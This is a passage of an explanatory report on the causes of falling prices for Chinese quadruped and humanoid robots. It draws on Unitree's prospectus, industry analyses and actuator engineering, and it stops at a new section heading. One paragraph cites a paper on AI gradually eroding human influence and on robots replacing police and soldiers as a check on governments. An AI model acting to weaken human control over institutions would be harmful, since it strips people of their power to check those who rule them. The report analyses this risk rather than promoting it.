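# Manufacturing scale and new materials as causes of falling robot costs

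## What could make a robot cheaper, and why does the cause matter?

Legged robots move by stepping instead of rolling. Quadrupeds, often called robot dogs, walk on four legs, while humanoids have a human-like body, usually with two legs and two arms. Universities buy both for research, companies use quadrupeds to inspect power grids and gas pipelines, and shops and tourist sites display robots (ChinaTalk, *Unitree Goes Public*, 2026). Chinese manufacturers have cut the prices of both steeply within a few years. The average price of a humanoid from Unitree, a Hangzhou company that makes both types, fell from about 593,400 yuan in 2023 to about 167,600 yuan in the first nine months of 2025, according to the company's prospectus (reported in Hernández Dalas, *Unitree IPO shows a real hardware business*, 2026).

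A fall of that size could have several different causes. Factories may have learned to build the same robot for less. Makers may have started selling a smaller robot, or accepting less profit on each one. Or someone may have found a better magnet. To tell these causes apart, we first need to know what is inside the robot.

### The parts of a robot and their share of the bill

Most of a robot's cost is in its joints. Each joint is moved by an actuator, which contains a motor, a gearbox, an encoder that measures the joint's position, and the electronics that drive the motor. Inside the motor, current in copper coils pushes against permanent magnets. *Industry Overview*, a chapter in a Chinese actuator maker's draft Hong Kong listing document of 2026, lists the main raw materials as neodymium-iron-boron magnets, enamelled copper wire, and thin sheets of silicon steel.

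A small electric motor spins fast but with little turning force (torque), so most robot joints need a reducer, a gearbox that trades speed for torque. In a planetary reducer, the motor turns a central "sun" gear, which drives several "planet" gears around the inside of a stationary toothed ring. The reduction ratio is the total number of teeth on the sun and ring divided by the number on the sun. With 20 teeth on the sun and 100 on the ring, the ratio is 120/20, or 6:1, so the motor turns six times for each turn of the joint, and the joint gets nearly six times the torque, with the rest lost to friction. A harmonic reducer flexes a thin toothed ring against a rigid one. It reaches much higher ratios with no play between the teeth, but it wastes more energy. Some humanoids also use planetary roller screws, precision parts that turn a motor's rotation into a strong push or pull.

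The research quadruped in *QLAUN* (2026) uses ordinary actuators, each combining a bought brushless motor, encoder and driver board with a 3D-printed 8:1 planetary reducer. The robot runs on a lithium-ion battery and needs twelve of these actuators, one for each of the three joints in each leg. *AGILOped* (2025), a design for a small open-source humanoid, calls for ten ready-made actuators at $545 each, or $5,450 in total, excluding the battery and computer.

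Besides actuators, a legged robot has a battery, a computer, a frame, and sensors such as cameras and the inertial units that register tilt and acceleration. The bill of materials lists all these parts with their costs, before assembly, overheads and profit. For a humanoid, it currently totals roughly $30,000 to $150,000, according to *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins*, an April 2026 article by the consultancy McKinsey. The article divides the total as follows.

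| Part of a humanoid | Share of the bill of materials |
|---|---|
| Actuators | 40 to 60 percent |
| Sensing and perception | 10 to 20 percent |
| Computing and control | 10 to 15 percent |
| Structure | 5 to 10 percent |
| Battery | 5 to 10 percent |

Wiring, cooling and other items make up the rest. These shares limit how much any one change can save directly. Even a free frame would cut the total cost by at most a tenth.

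Other analysts give actuators a smaller share of the cost. The research firm Interact Analysis, in RoboticsTomorrow's *Joint actuators* (2025), puts it above 30 percent in a high-end humanoid and above 50 percent in some basic versions without dexterous hands. In *Humanoid robots 2026* (2026), the consultancy Roland Berger models robots for 2035, with actuators accounting for $4,000 of an $11,000 bill for an advanced humanoid (36 percent) and $1,265 of $3,900 for an entry-level one (32 percent). Part of the gap arises because Roland Berger lists hands separately, while McKinsey counts most of a hand under actuators and sensors. Roland Berger's figures are also projections that assume actuators will have become much cheaper. Actuators are still the largest item in both consultancies' breakdowns, so a large fall in the cost of a humanoid almost has to involve them.

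### Price, unit cost and gross margin

What a buyer pays is a poor guide to what a robot costs to make. Unit cost is the maker's cost of sales divided by the number of robots sold, and gross margin is the share of the selling price left after unit cost. The three quantities fit together in one line:

price = unit cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

Suppose a company sells a robot for $10,000 and spends $6,000 to produce it, for a gross margin of 40 percent. A year later the price is $7,000. If production still costs $6,000, the margin has shrunk to about 14 percent, and the full price cut has come out of the company's profit. If production costs have fallen to $2,800, the margin has risen to 60 percent because cost fell faster than price. The price is the same in both cases, and only the company's accounts can show which one occurred, so filings such as Unitree's matter. Unitree's gross margin on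 its core businesses was 60.13 percent in 2025, according to Global Times' *Unitree Robotics kicks off STAR market IPO pricing* (2026).

### Seven possible causes of a lower price

The most familiar possible cause of cheaper robots is higher production volume. A maker that builds ten thousand robots instead of a hundred spreads the cost of moulds, test rigs and engineers over more machines and buys its parts on better terms. McKinsey finds that demand for humanoid parts is currently too low for suppliers to justify dedicated production lines, and that robots stay expensive without those lines. A large, predictable order would justify the lines and so lower the cost of the robots.

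Higher production in other industries can also make robots cheaper, even if robot output doesn't grow. Electric cars need motors, drive electronics, magnets, bearings and battery cells, and robot makers buy versions of the same parts from factories that the car industry paid for. Some robot parts benefit less than others. McKinsey lists harmonic reducers, planetary roller screws and six-axis force sensors among the parts with few suppliers and a high risk of shortage, and finds that the force sensors in particular gain little from car or consumer production.

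Better design lowers cost at any production volume. *Comparison between External and Internal Single Stage Planetary gearbox actuators* (Singh, Kapa and colleagues, 2025) describes one example. Because harmonic reducers are inefficient, a robot that uses them needs a torque sensor at each joint's output, which adds cost and complexity. A strong motor with a low-ratio planetary reducer, called quasi-direct drive, doesn't need that sensor. The team also compared actuators with the planetary gears outside the motor and in the hollow space inside it. At a ratio of 6:1, moving the gears inside cut the actuator's calculated mass from 1.508 to 1.386 kilograms, with no loss of efficiency. Both versions used carbon steel for the gears and aluminium for most of the rest, so the saving came from geometry rather than new materials. These figures come from computer models of actuators that the team had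 not yet manufactured, and they measure weight rather than cost.

In-house production removes the supplier's margin and lets a company design its parts to work together. Unitree told the Shanghai Stock Exchange that this was its key strategy for cutting costs, though ChinaTalk notes that it still buys commodity items such as battery cells, flash storage and the main computing board. KrASIA's *What is the secret behind Unitree's high gross margins?* adds that the company uses the same joint drives and other modules in its quadrupeds and humanoids, so both product lines add to the production volume of the shared parts. McKinsey is less enthusiastic about in-house production in general. It notes that a company that makes everything itself also bears all the manufacturing overhead, and that many humanoid makers do so only because no suitable supplier exists.

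Smaller or simpler robots are cheaper, so the average price can fall when they make up a larger share of sales. Roland Berger expects an advanced humanoid of 165 to 180 centimetres to sell for $20,000 to $30,000 in 2035, and an entry-level one of 120 to 140 centimetres, with a limited range of tasks, for $8,000 to $10,000. If a maker sells one large robot at $40,000 and one small one at $10,000, its average price is $25,000. If it sells one large and nine small robots the next year at the same prices, the average falls to $13,000. This effect of product mix is easy to overlook, and it may account for part of any fall in average prices.

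A robot can become cheaper because its maker accepts a lower profit margin, either under pressure from competitors or to win customers. These price cuts are limited, since no company can sell below cost forever, and they can be reversed if margins rise again.

New materials are the remaining possible cause of lower costs. A stronger magnet would let a smaller motor deliver the same torque. A lighter frame would let the robot use weaker actuators and a smaller battery, so a material can reduce the cost of parts that do not contain it. A new material can also improve performance while making the robot more expensive.

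The seven causes are not independent. High volume makes it worthwhile to bring production in-house, and a new design may need both fewer parts and less metal. Dividing a price fall into seven exact percentages would therefore be false precision, but it is often possible to rule a cause in or out, or to put bounds on the size of its effect.

### When is a material new?

The word "material" covers three situations that people often confuse. A new material is a substance or composition that no industry has used commercially for the part in question, such as a magnet composition that exists only in laboratories. A substitution applies a known material to robots, such as PEEK, a strong, heat-resistant plastic. Roland Berger lists PEEK for humanoid frames and describes it as already proven in aerospace and medicine, at five to ten times the price of normal industrial plastics. A robot maker that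 adopts it still has to do engineering work and test durability, but doesn't have to discover a new material. The third situation is cheaper supply of a known material, where a magnet has the same composition as before but costs less because a mine, a refinery or a nearby supplier has improved.

This distinction applies to two claims in *Industry Overview*. The first is that "new materials" have led to breakthroughs by Chinese firms in the torque of motors that drive a joint without a reducer. The passage doesn't name the materials or state any saving, and it relies on a report that the actuator maker commissioned, so it is weak evidence of a discovery and doesn't show that costs fell. The second is that a stable domestic supply of rare-earth magnets has given Chinese producers a cost advantage. This is plausible, since McKinsey puts China's share of magnet processing and refining at 90 percent,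 but the advantage would come from a lower price for a known material.

### The experience curve

Economists have a standard way to describe how cost falls as production grows. In 1936 Theodore Wright, an aeronautical engineer, published a study of aeroplane costs, and his pattern now goes by the name of the experience curve or Wright's law:

C = C₁ × X^(−b)

Here C is the cost of a unit, C₁ the cost of the first one, X the total number produced so far, and b a positive number that sets how steeply cost falls. Doubling X multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), whatever the value of X. The learning rate, the fraction by which cost falls with each doubling, is therefore 1 − 2^(−b).

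*Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021) gives a learning rate of 20 percent for Wright's aeroplanes, which corresponds to a b of about 0.32. At that rate, if the thousandth robot cost $10,000, the two-thousandth would cost $8,000 and the four-thousandth $6,400. Halving the cost takes a little over three doublings, or about 8.6 times the original cumulative output. A young industry can reach that in a few years, but a mature one may need decades, because each doubling requires making as many new units as have ever been made before.

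An experience curve relates cost to cumulative production but doesn't show why cost falls. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, tested the curve on 51 products and technologies and found that it forecast costs reasonably well, within margins of error that their method could estimate. They also point out that economies of scale, input prices and research affect cost at the same time, and that causation can run the other way, because lower prices increase sales and therefore production. When output grows at a steady rate, forecasts based on cumulative production are about as accurate as forecasts based only on time. If a robot maker's costs fell by 20 percent with each doubling of cumulative production, the cause could be practice, cheaper batteries from the car industry or, in principle, a new alloy, and the learning rate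 would look the same in each case.

The curve also applies only once a product is on the market; before that, costs may rise. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) warns that any such formula is likely to fail when the technology changes substantially. A material that replaced today's motors altogether would be such a change, and past robot prices would be little help in forecasting its effect.

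### Why the cause matters

The reason a robot gets cheaper affects whether its price will keep falling and which buyers benefit. Savings from a thinner margin run out. Savings from a smaller robot may be worthless to a buyer who needs a large one. Savings from volume continue as long as buyers keep ordering, and a buyer with enough money can speed them up by ordering more. Savings from new materials can depend on discoveries, which nobody can schedule.

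The difference also matters politically. Rulers have always needed other people to do their policing and fighting. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how AI could erode human influence over institutions, treats this need as a check on governments, because soldiers and police officers can refuse an order, and a ruler who harms the population they come from risks losing their support. Replacing them with machines, whether for surveillance or for force, would weaken that check. A forecast of when a government could police its population with robots therefore depends on what would make the robots affordable. If that requires a material nobody has found, the date is as uncertain as the discovery, and government spending can do little to settle it. If known materials and more factories are enough, the hardware could arrive in the time it takes to expand production, and a determined government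 could speed this up by ordering robots itself.

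## How much have Chinese robots fallen in price, and how much in cost?

For one maker, Unitree, the accounts show fairly precisely how much prices and costs have fallen. The company published its prospectus under its Chinese name, 宇树科技, in May 2026, three months before its shares began trading in Shanghai. *首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市招股说明书* gives the number of quadrupeds and humanoids sold each year from 2023 to 2025, along with the revenue and cost of sales for each type. Dividing revenue and cost of sales by the number sold gives each type's average price and unit cost. Unit cost includes materials, assembly labour and factory overheads, but not research, advertising or head-office salaries, which are recorded elsewhere in the accounts.

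| Unitree's sales | Robots sold | Average price (yuan) | Unit cost (yuan) | Gross profit per robot (yuan) | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids, 2023 | 5 | 593,400 | 73,200 | 520,200 | 87.7% |
| Humanoids, 2024 | 412 | 260,400 | 80,100 | 180,400 | 69.3% |
| Humanoids, 2025 | 5,215 | 166,400 | 61,300 | 105,100 | 63.2% |
| Quadrupeds, 2023 | 3,121 | 38,300 | 21,500 | 16,700 | 43.7% |
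| Quadrupeds, 2024 | 7,136 | 32,300 | 15,600 | 16,700 | 51.6% |
| Quadrupeds, 2025 | 23,037 | 30,300 | 13,100 | 17,200 | 56.7% |

Amounts are rounded to the nearest hundred yuan. In mid-2026, 10,000 yuan was worth a little under $1,500.

### Humanoids

Between 2023 and 2025, the average price of a Unitree humanoid fell by about 427,000 yuan, while the unit cost fell by about 11,900 yuan. Cheaper production therefore accounts for about 3 percent of the price fall, and a lower gross profit per robot accounts for the rest.

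That split is arithmetically correct but close to useless, because Unitree sold only five humanoids in 2023, all early examples of the adult-sized H1. Commercial humanoids were so scarce that the company could charge nearly 600,000 yuan for a machine that cost 73,000 to build, and Unitree warns investors that these sales are not comparable with later years. The 88 percent margin was also less lucrative than it looks, because Unitree spent about 3.75 million yuan in 2023 developing its first full-size humanoid. That spending came to 750,000 yuan for each one sold, or ten times the unit cost.

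Starting from 2023 also distorts the history of cost. According to China Daily's *Humanoid robots enter mass market* (2026), Unitree's average production cost for a humanoid fell from 73,200 yuan in 2023 to 62,200 by the third quarter of 2025 because it made its core components in-house. Both figures are consistent with the prospectus, but unit cost first rose to about 80,100 yuan in 2024, even though Unitree introduced a smaller and cheaper model that year. The company gives no reason for the rise, and there may not be one, since the 2023 average covers only five robots.

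A better comparison is between 2024 and 2025. Unitree's average price fell by about 94,000 yuan, or 36 percent, and its unit cost fell by about 18,800 yuan, or 23 percent. Lower production cost therefore accounted for a fifth of the price drop in yuan, and the rest came from a lower gross profit on each robot.

Another reasonable way to count is to assume that Unitree sets its prices as a fixed multiple of unit cost. At the 2024 margin, the 2025 unit cost would have implied a price of about 199,300 yuan, so cheaper production would explain about 61,000 of the 94,000 yuan, or nearly two thirds. Whether a fifth or two thirds is the better figure depends on what Unitree would have charged if its costs had not fallen, which accounts cannot show. The lower figure measures only where the money for the price cut came from, and it needs no assumption about how the company sets prices.

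A more serious problem with both figures is that the mix of products changed. In May 2024 Unitree released the G1, a humanoid about the height of a seven- or eight-year-old child, and it quickly became the company's main humanoid. Unitree states that the G1 has a lower price, unit cost and margin than the H1. Suppose every H1 sold for 600,000 yuan and every G1 for 100,000 in both years. If the H1's share of sales dropped from 32 to 13 percent, the average price would fall from about 260,000 to about 166,000 yuan without any price cut. The real shares are not public, and mix can't be the full explanation because Unitree did cut prices in 2025. But the price of a given humanoid probably fell by much less than 36 percent, and some of the 18,800-yuan cost saving must also come from building smaller robots.

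Unitree gives the shift to the G1 and the 2025 price cuts as the direct reasons for the lower average price, and falling unit costs and growing competition as the underlying causes. Finance chief Wang Feng told an online investor meeting in August 2026 that savings in production and purchasing had continued to lower the unit cost of humanoids (郑, 2026, *宇树科技 IPO路演 募资近半投向“大脑”研发*). Unitree doesn't quantify any of these causes.

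A smaller gross profit per robot did not leave Unitree poorer, because it sold far more robots. By the company's calculation, lower humanoid prices reduced its 2025 revenue by 490 million yuan, while higher sales volume added 1.25 billion. Higher volume also spread research, selling and administrative expenses, which unit cost leaves out, over more robots. Counting both types of robot, these expenses fell from about 32,300 yuan per robot sold in 2023 to about 11,900 yuan in 2025, excluding a one-off award of shares to employees. A company in that position can accept a much thinner margin on each robot and still earn more overall. Unitree lost 18 million yuan in 2023, before one-off items, and made 591 million in 2025. The split between cost and margin therefore understates what volume contributed, because part of the reduction in margin was possible only with research expenses spread over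 five thousand humanoids instead of five.

### Quadrupeds

Unitree's quadrupeds show almost the reverse pattern. From 2023 to 2025, their average price fell by about 8,000 yuan (21 percent) and their unit cost by about 8,400 yuan (39 percent), so the gross margin rose by 13 percentage points.

Unitree passed nearly all of its cost savings on to buyers. Its gross profit on each quadruped barely changed, from 16,700 yuan in 2023 to 17,200 in 2025. Its gross margin rose mainly because the price fell while the profit per robot stayed about the same.

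The mix of models sold affects these figures too, in both directions. Unitree says that the Go2, a small consumer model, made up more of its sales in 2024 and pulled the average price down, and that larger industrial models, the B2 and the wheeled-leg B2-W, later raised the margin. The 39 percent fall in unit cost is therefore not the fall for any one robot. But it is based on thousands of sales each year, and Unitree attributes the underlying savings mostly to changes in its production process and partly to cheaper purchasing as volume grew. These figures are much stronger evidence of falling production costs than the humanoid figures are.

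### Prices of individual models

List prices avoid the problem of product mix because each applies to one model. But a starting price covers only the most basic version, and Chinese list prices include value-added tax, which the revenue figures above exclude. The table shows starting prices for several humanoids. Sizes and joint counts come from the makers, and weights and heights are approximate except for the Walker S3.

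| Humanoid | Height and weight | Joints | Starting price (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree H1, 2023 | 1.8 m, 47 kg | 19 | 650,000 |
| Unitree G1, 2024 | 1.3 m, 35 kg | 23 | 99,000 |
| Unitree R1, 2025 | 1.2 m, 25 kg | 26 at launch | 39,900, then 29,900 from June 2026 |
| Noetix Bumi, 2025 | 0.9 m, 12 kg | 21 | 9,998 |
| UBTECH Walker S3, 2026 | 1.74 m, 59.3 kg | 51 | 180,000 |

Across Unitree's three models, the starting price fell by 95 percent in three years. But the R1 is a third shorter than the H1 and weighs about half as much. It can use weaker motors, a smaller battery and a lighter frame, and it can't do the same physical work, so its low price doesn't help someone who wants an adult-sized robot to carry boxes. Even the G1, in its basic version, lifts only about 2 kilograms with each arm.

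The Bumi, from the Beijing start-up Noetix, was one of the first consumer humanoids to sell for less than 10,000 yuan, but at 12 kilograms it weighs no more than a small robot dog. Booster Robotics' K1, which China Daily lists at 29,900 yuan, is also small, at under a metre tall. These products have made humanoids affordable to families and schools, but because they are so small, their prices are poor evidence that the cost of making a full-size humanoid has fallen sharply.

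The R1 is the closest example of a price cut on an unchanged product. Unitree lowered its starting price from 39,900 to 29,900 yuan in June 2026, a cut of 25 percent, according to Xinhua's *Unitree makes humanoid robots more affordable* (2026). China Daily gives 26,900 yuan for a dual-arm R1, which appears to be a separate version. The 25 percent cut may still overstate the fall in price for the same robot, since a maker can lower a starting price by introducing a more basic version.

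For full-size robots, the most useful comparison is between the H1 and the Walker S3, which UBTECH, a Shenzhen company listed in Hong Kong, released on 29 November 2026. The S3 is 1.74 metres tall, weighs 59.3 kilograms and has 51 joints, according to 东方财富网's *优必选发布新一代人形机器人* (2026). UBTECH designed it for sorting, carrying, loading machines and inspecting goods. It is nearly as tall as the H1, weighs more and has more than twice as many joints, yet it starts at 180,000 yuan, 72 percent below the H1's 650,000. 中财网's *优必选Walker S3降价至18万 机器人量产拐点加速* (2026) reports this price, which it puts at about half that of the previous model, the S2. The article is a short market item that doesn't give sources for its figures, so the price needs confirmation from actual orders. If it holds, full-size humanoids have become several times cheaper since 2023, although the H1's original price included an enormous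 margin.

Other reports also show larger robots getting cheaper, though by widely varying amounts. China Daily reports that Leju, another Shenzhen maker, told investors the average price of its Kuavo humanoids fell by nearly 26 percent in 2025, to 308,100 yuan. The newspaper also lists an industrial humanoid from Astribot, the T1, at 89,900 yuan. In August 2026 Zhao Tongyang, chief executive of the Shenzhen company EngineAI, said that a general-purpose humanoid able to do practical work now costs less than 100,000 yuan, down from more than a million three years earlier. TechNode's *ENGINEAI says general-purpose humanoid robot costs have fallen below RMB100,000* (2026) reports the remark, which excludes toys, but does not include a bill of materials or name the robots being compared. It is unclear whether Zhao meant the cost of making a robot or the price of buying one. If he meant the cost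 of making one, his earlier figure of more than a million yuan is hard to reconcile with the 73,200 yuan that Unitree spent on each H1 in 2023.

Quadruped prices started falling earlier. Unitree launched the Go1 in 2021 at $2,700 and its successor, the Go2, in 2023 at $1,600. The Go2 has the same number of joints, twelve, and is slightly heavier, at about 15 kilograms against 12, so the 41 percent fall did not come from making the robot smaller. But few professional buyers pay the starting price. The cheapest Go2 lists at just under 10,000 yuan in China and doesn't let users program its movements, so laboratories buy more expensive versions. Those versions and the industrial models help explain why the average Unitree quadruped sold for 30,300 yuan in 2025, three times the Go2's starting price.

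The most popular comparison, between Chinese robot dogs and Spot, a quadruped from the American company Boston Dynamics, needs the same care. Spot went on general sale in 2020 at $74,500, about 47 times the price of a basic Go2. But Spot weighs about 33 kilograms, carries 14, and inspects industrial sites on its own, while a Go2 weighs half as much and carries about 8. Unitree's counterpart to Spot is the B2, an industrial robot that weighs about 60 kilograms and can walk with a load of more than 40. Unitree sells the B2 by quotation, so it has no public list price to compare with Spot's.

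The average price of Unitree's quadrupeds suggests that its industrial models sell for far more than a Go2. For example, if nine out of ten quadrupeds sold in 2025 brought in 15,000 yuan each, the tenth would have had to bring in about 168,000 yuan to produce the actual average. Those shares are invented, so the result is not an estimate of the B2's price. But the actual price gap between Chinese and American industrial quadrupeds is certainly much smaller than 47 to 1.

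### Are the low prices a price war or a subsidy?

If Chinese makers are selling robots at a loss to drive out competitors, or the state is subsidizing them, today's prices are a poor guide to what robots cost to make and may not last. Unitree's prospectus provides some support for the first possibility. The company says it lowered humanoid prices in 2025 partly to hold its market position, and it warns that falling demand from short-term users, such as robot rental firms, could lead to more price competition.

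The prospectus also compares Unitree with four Chinese competitors: UBTECH, Leju, Deep Robotics (which makes quadrupeds) and Dobot (which mainly makes robot arms that work alongside people). The table compares each company's gross margin with its spending on selling, administration and research. The last column shows the difference for 2025, before grants, interest and tax.

| Company | Gross margin, 2023 | Gross margin, 2025 | Selling, administration and research, 2025 (share of revenue) | Difference |
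|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree | 44.8% | 60.4% | 40.4% | +20 points |
| Deep Robotics | 33.5% | 52.8% | 47.0% | +6 points |
| Dobot | 48.5% | 46.5% | 72.2% | −26 points |
| UBTECH | 31.5% | 37.7% | 65.7% | −28 points |
| Leju | 50.5% | 40.8% | 70.1% | −29 points |

Without the one-off share award, Unitree's surplus would be 41 points.

All five companies sold their products for well over production cost in 2025, and three had higher margins than in 2023. Leju fits the price-war explanation best, since its margin fell by almost ten percentage points in two years, but it also switched from small educational humanoids to full-size ones over the same period.

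The last column shows that Dobot, UBTECH and Leju each spent far more than they earned once research and selling costs are included, and their shareholders made up the difference. A buyer of a Leju robot in 2025 paid for the parts and assembly but not for a full share of the engineering. In that limited sense, investors are subsidising robots. If investors stopped funding them, these companies would have to raise prices, sell many more robots or cut research. Unitree's example suggests that selling many more is possible, since its overheads fell from 63 percent of revenue in 2023 to 20 percent in 2025, excluding the share award.

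These margins cover whole companies, and humanoids made up less than 5 percent of Dobot's and Deep Robotics' revenue. They also leave out Noetix, EngineAI and AgiBot, a Shanghai company that is now the largest humanoid maker by shipments. The Bumi may well sell for less than it costs to build, and no published accounts rule that out.

State support is easier to measure, at least for Unitree. In 2025 the company received about 18 million yuan in government grants and 104 million in tax relief, which together equaled 7 percent of revenue, or about 4,300 yuan for each robot sold. Unitree's profit before one-off items was nearly five times this support. Support fell from about 10 percent of revenue in 2023 to 7 percent in 2025, so it can't explain why prices fell over those years. Most of the tax relief came from a reduced rate of tax on profits, which doesn't help a company that sells at a loss.

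Some forms of support don't show up in these accounts. A local government may have given a gearbox supplier cheap land or loans, which would lower the price Unitree pays for parts. Public money also reaches the industry through its customers. Z Finance's *宇树上市首份季报* (2026), an analysis of Unitree's first results as a listed company, cites a September 2026 Reuters report that Chinese regulators had informally slowed some humanoid makers' stock market listings, partly out of concern about whether revenue from government-backed projects would last. Unlike a production subsidy, government-backed purchases raise demand, which on its own would tend to keep prices up. They lower prices only indirectly, by paying for the volume that makes production cheaper.

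Evidence of a price war grew stronger in 2026. Z Finance cites figures from the research firm Counterpoint showing that AgiBot shipped about 9,700 humanoids in the first half of the year and Unitree just over 7,000. Unitree's third-quarter revenue rose 70 percent from a year earlier to 665 million yuan, but its net profit fell 17 percent to 113 million. Its gross margin dropped from 58.4 percent in the first quarter to 50.6 percent in the third.

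Most of the fall in Unitree's profit came from higher research spending rather than lower robot prices. Yicai Global's *Unitree Drops as Profit Shrinks 17%, R&D Expenses Surge 250%* (2026) reports that research spending rose by 250 percent in the third quarter, to 127 million yuan, chiefly because the company was developing AI models and paying for computing power. That was about 91 million yuan more than a year earlier. If the gross margin had stayed at its first-quarter level, third-quarter gross profit would have been about 52 million yuan higher.

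Lower prices, higher unit costs and a change in the mix of models could each have contributed to the shrinking margin. If unit costs and the mix of models had stayed the same, a fall from 58.4 to 50.6 percent would mean that Unitree cut its prices by 16 percent on average. Unitree did cut the R1's price in June, and 胡 (2026) notes in *增收不增利，宇树科技第三季度净利润环比下降49.55%* that the prices of some humanoid models have been falling as the supply chain develops. But Unitree also reported that memory chip prices rose steeply worldwide in early 2026, which would raise its unit costs, and the cheaper R1 may have made up more of its sales. The quarterly results don't include sales and costs for each model, so the causes can't be separated as they can for 2024 and 2025.

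Unitree can afford to keep cutting prices. It held 7.35 billion yuan in cash at the end of September, most of it from its share sale, and even in the third quarter it sold its products for about twice what they cost to make. If it accepted UBTECH's 2025 margin of 37.7 percent, it could make a one-time price cut of another fifth without any improvement in production.

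## Which design and production changes lowered the cost?

Unitree's accounts show that its quadrupeds became much cheaper to make between 2023 and 2025, but not which engineering changes were responsible. To identify those changes, we have to examine the robots' components and what their makers buy. We start with the joints because they account for the largest share of the cost.

### A simpler joint

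Early legged robots had expensive joints. Boston Dynamics drove its first quadrupeds and humanoids with hydraulics, in which a pump forces oil into cylinders. Hydraulic joints are very strong and absorb shocks well, but they are noisy, waste energy and can leak. Most two-legged research robots used electric motors with harmonic reducers, often at ratios of 100:1 or more. At such high ratios, outside forces barely affect the motor, so these robots need separate force sensors. Some designers measured force by putting a spring in each joint and tracking how far it stretched, but the spring made the joint slower to control.

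The cheaper solution is quasi-direct drive, with a wider motor and a much lower gear ratio. A motor's torque is roughly

torque ≈ 2π × σ × r² × L

where r is the radius of the rotor (the part that spins), L is its length, and σ is the magnetic pull on each square metre of its surface. The pull acts on an area of 2πrL at a distance r from the axle, so the radius counts twice. Doubling the width of a motor quadruples its torque with the same kinds of magnet and wire. A better material could raise only σ.

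A low gear ratio also makes the joint tougher and simpler. A ratio of N multiplies the rotor's effective inertia at the joint by N², which is 10,000 at 100:1 but only 36 at 6:1. When the foot of a low-ratio robot hits the ground, the shock turns the motor instead of breaking gear teeth. Low-ratio gears also have little friction, so the robot can estimate the force on its foot from the motor current, which its electronics already measure, instead of using a torque sensor.

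Sangbae Kim's laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) developed the approach in the 2010s on a series of running quadrupeds called Cheetah. In 2018 Ben Katz, a student there, designed a low-cost version for the much smaller Mini Cheetah. He started from parts sold for drones and model aircraft, and fitted a 6:1 planetary reducer into the hollow middle of the motor. Many suppliers now sell actuators derived from his design, according to *AGILOped*. Wang Xingxing built XDog, a low-cost quadruped, for his master's thesis in 2016, after the first Cheetahs but before the Mini Cheetah. He founded Unitree the same year to develop it further.

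Much of the saving comes from the reducer. Knuhtsen, Ciminelli and Rintamaki (2026), in *China's Unitree Will Dominate Global Robotics*, estimate that the low-ratio design is up to 80 percent cheaper than one with a harmonic reducer, and that it wastes 2 to 5 percent of the energy instead of 10 to 15 percent. Many workshops can cut planetary gears on standard machines, whereas a harmonic reducer takes about 13 steps to make, including hours of heat treatment so that its thin ring can flex without cracking. Its teeth must also be accurate to a few thousandths of a millimetre.

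The drawback of low gear reduction is heat, because the motor needs more current to produce the same torque. The heat in its windings rises with the square of the current, so doubling the torque produces four times the heat. The first G1s could hold 2 kilograms at arm's length for only a few seconds, and then needed about half an hour to cool. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that by mid-2026 a G1 could hold 5 kilograms at arm's length for about a minute, or carry them with bent arms for 10 to 15 minutes. They credit design changes such as denser copper windings and, from October 2025, active cooling around the pelvis. Unitree sold a cheap joint early and improved it later, while its customers, mostly researchers and hobbyists, put up with the overheating.

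Designers have since moved away from the very low gear ratios of the Mini Cheetah. The G1's small joints use two planetary stages with a combined ratio of about 20:1, and the actuators in *AGILOped* use 36:1. AGILOped's designers considered a wider actuator with a 7:1 ratio and about the same peak torque, but it weighed twice as much. These joints all use an ordinary planetary reducer that outside forces can still turn backwards.

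Low gear ratios also made the software easier to develop, and good control software partly makes up for less precise joints. *MEVITA* (Kawaharazuka, Sawaguchi et al., 2025) explains that a robot with low-ratio joints behaves more like its computer simulation, so it can learn to walk by trial and error in the simulation and then use what it has learned on real hardware.

The timing of Unitree's price cuts suggests that design mattered more than volume in the early years. Its first commercial quadruped, the Laikago, cost $45,000 in 2018. The A1 followed in 2020 at $15,000 and the Go1 in 2021 at $2,700, 94 percent less than the Laikago. Unitree was still small when most of this fall took place, and sold only 2,403 quadrupeds in 2022, according to an early draft of its prospectus (Unitree, 2026). The starting prices exaggerate the change, because the Go1 was smaller and most buyers paid for better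 versions. But the average quadruped sold in 2022 still cost only 38,600 yuan, about an eighth of the Laikago's price.

### Parts from drones, phones and cars

Parts made for other industries also kept costs down, and the link to the drone industry is the best documented. Sanrui, a company in Nanchang, makes drone motors and also sells robot actuators under its T-MOTOR brand. MEVITA, a two-legged metal robot from the University of Tokyo, uses ten of these actuators, and its designers ordered every part online.

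In a reply to questions from the Shenzhen Stock Exchange, Sanrui (2025) put world sales of motors, speed controllers and propellers for civilian drones at 10.3 billion yuan in 2024, up from 4.3 billion in 2019. Unitree spent 194 million yuan on materials and parts in 2024, less than a fiftieth as much. Sanrui alone sold 728 million yuan of drone equipment that year, while the exchange noted that its revenue from robots was small and a shrinking share of its business. Sanrui therefore gained most of the production experience behind its robot actuators by making drone equipment.

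Phones and other consumer electronics supply much of the rest. Analysts at China Post Securities, a Chinese brokerage, took apart a basic G1 in March 2026. Wallstreetcn's *Hardcore Teardown of Unitree G1 Robot* (2026) reports that they found a Rockchip processor of a kind common in tablets and television boxes, along with standard memory and storage chips. The lidar, which maps the surroundings with laser pulses, came from the drone maker DJI, and the depth camera from Intel. The analysts concluded that the G1's hardware consists of mature parts that any competitor could buy, and that Unitree's advantage is its motion-control software. Phones also made tilt and acceleration sensors cheap, and the one in *AGILOped* costs $30.

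The evidence that car production lowered robot costs is more indirect. China built 31.3 million vehicles in 2024, about 12.8 million of them electric or plug-in hybrid, and robot makers can use many of the same suppliers. But a car motor is far too large for a robot's knee, so robot makers benefit mainly from the suppliers' machines, skills and raw materials.

Car suppliers have also begun to make complete robot actuators. The Body Problem's *Sinew* collects reports that two Chinese car-parts makers, Sanhua and Tuopu, are supplying actuators for Tesla's humanoid, Optimus. Tesla has not confirmed Sanhua's reported order of $685 million. Boston Dynamics announced in January 2026 that it would develop actuators with Hyundai Mobis, a Korean car-parts maker, and its manager for the Atlas humanoid cited the car industry's "well-established cost structures" as a reason. These deals may lower future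 prices, but they came too late to explain the falls up to 2025.

### Robots built one at a time

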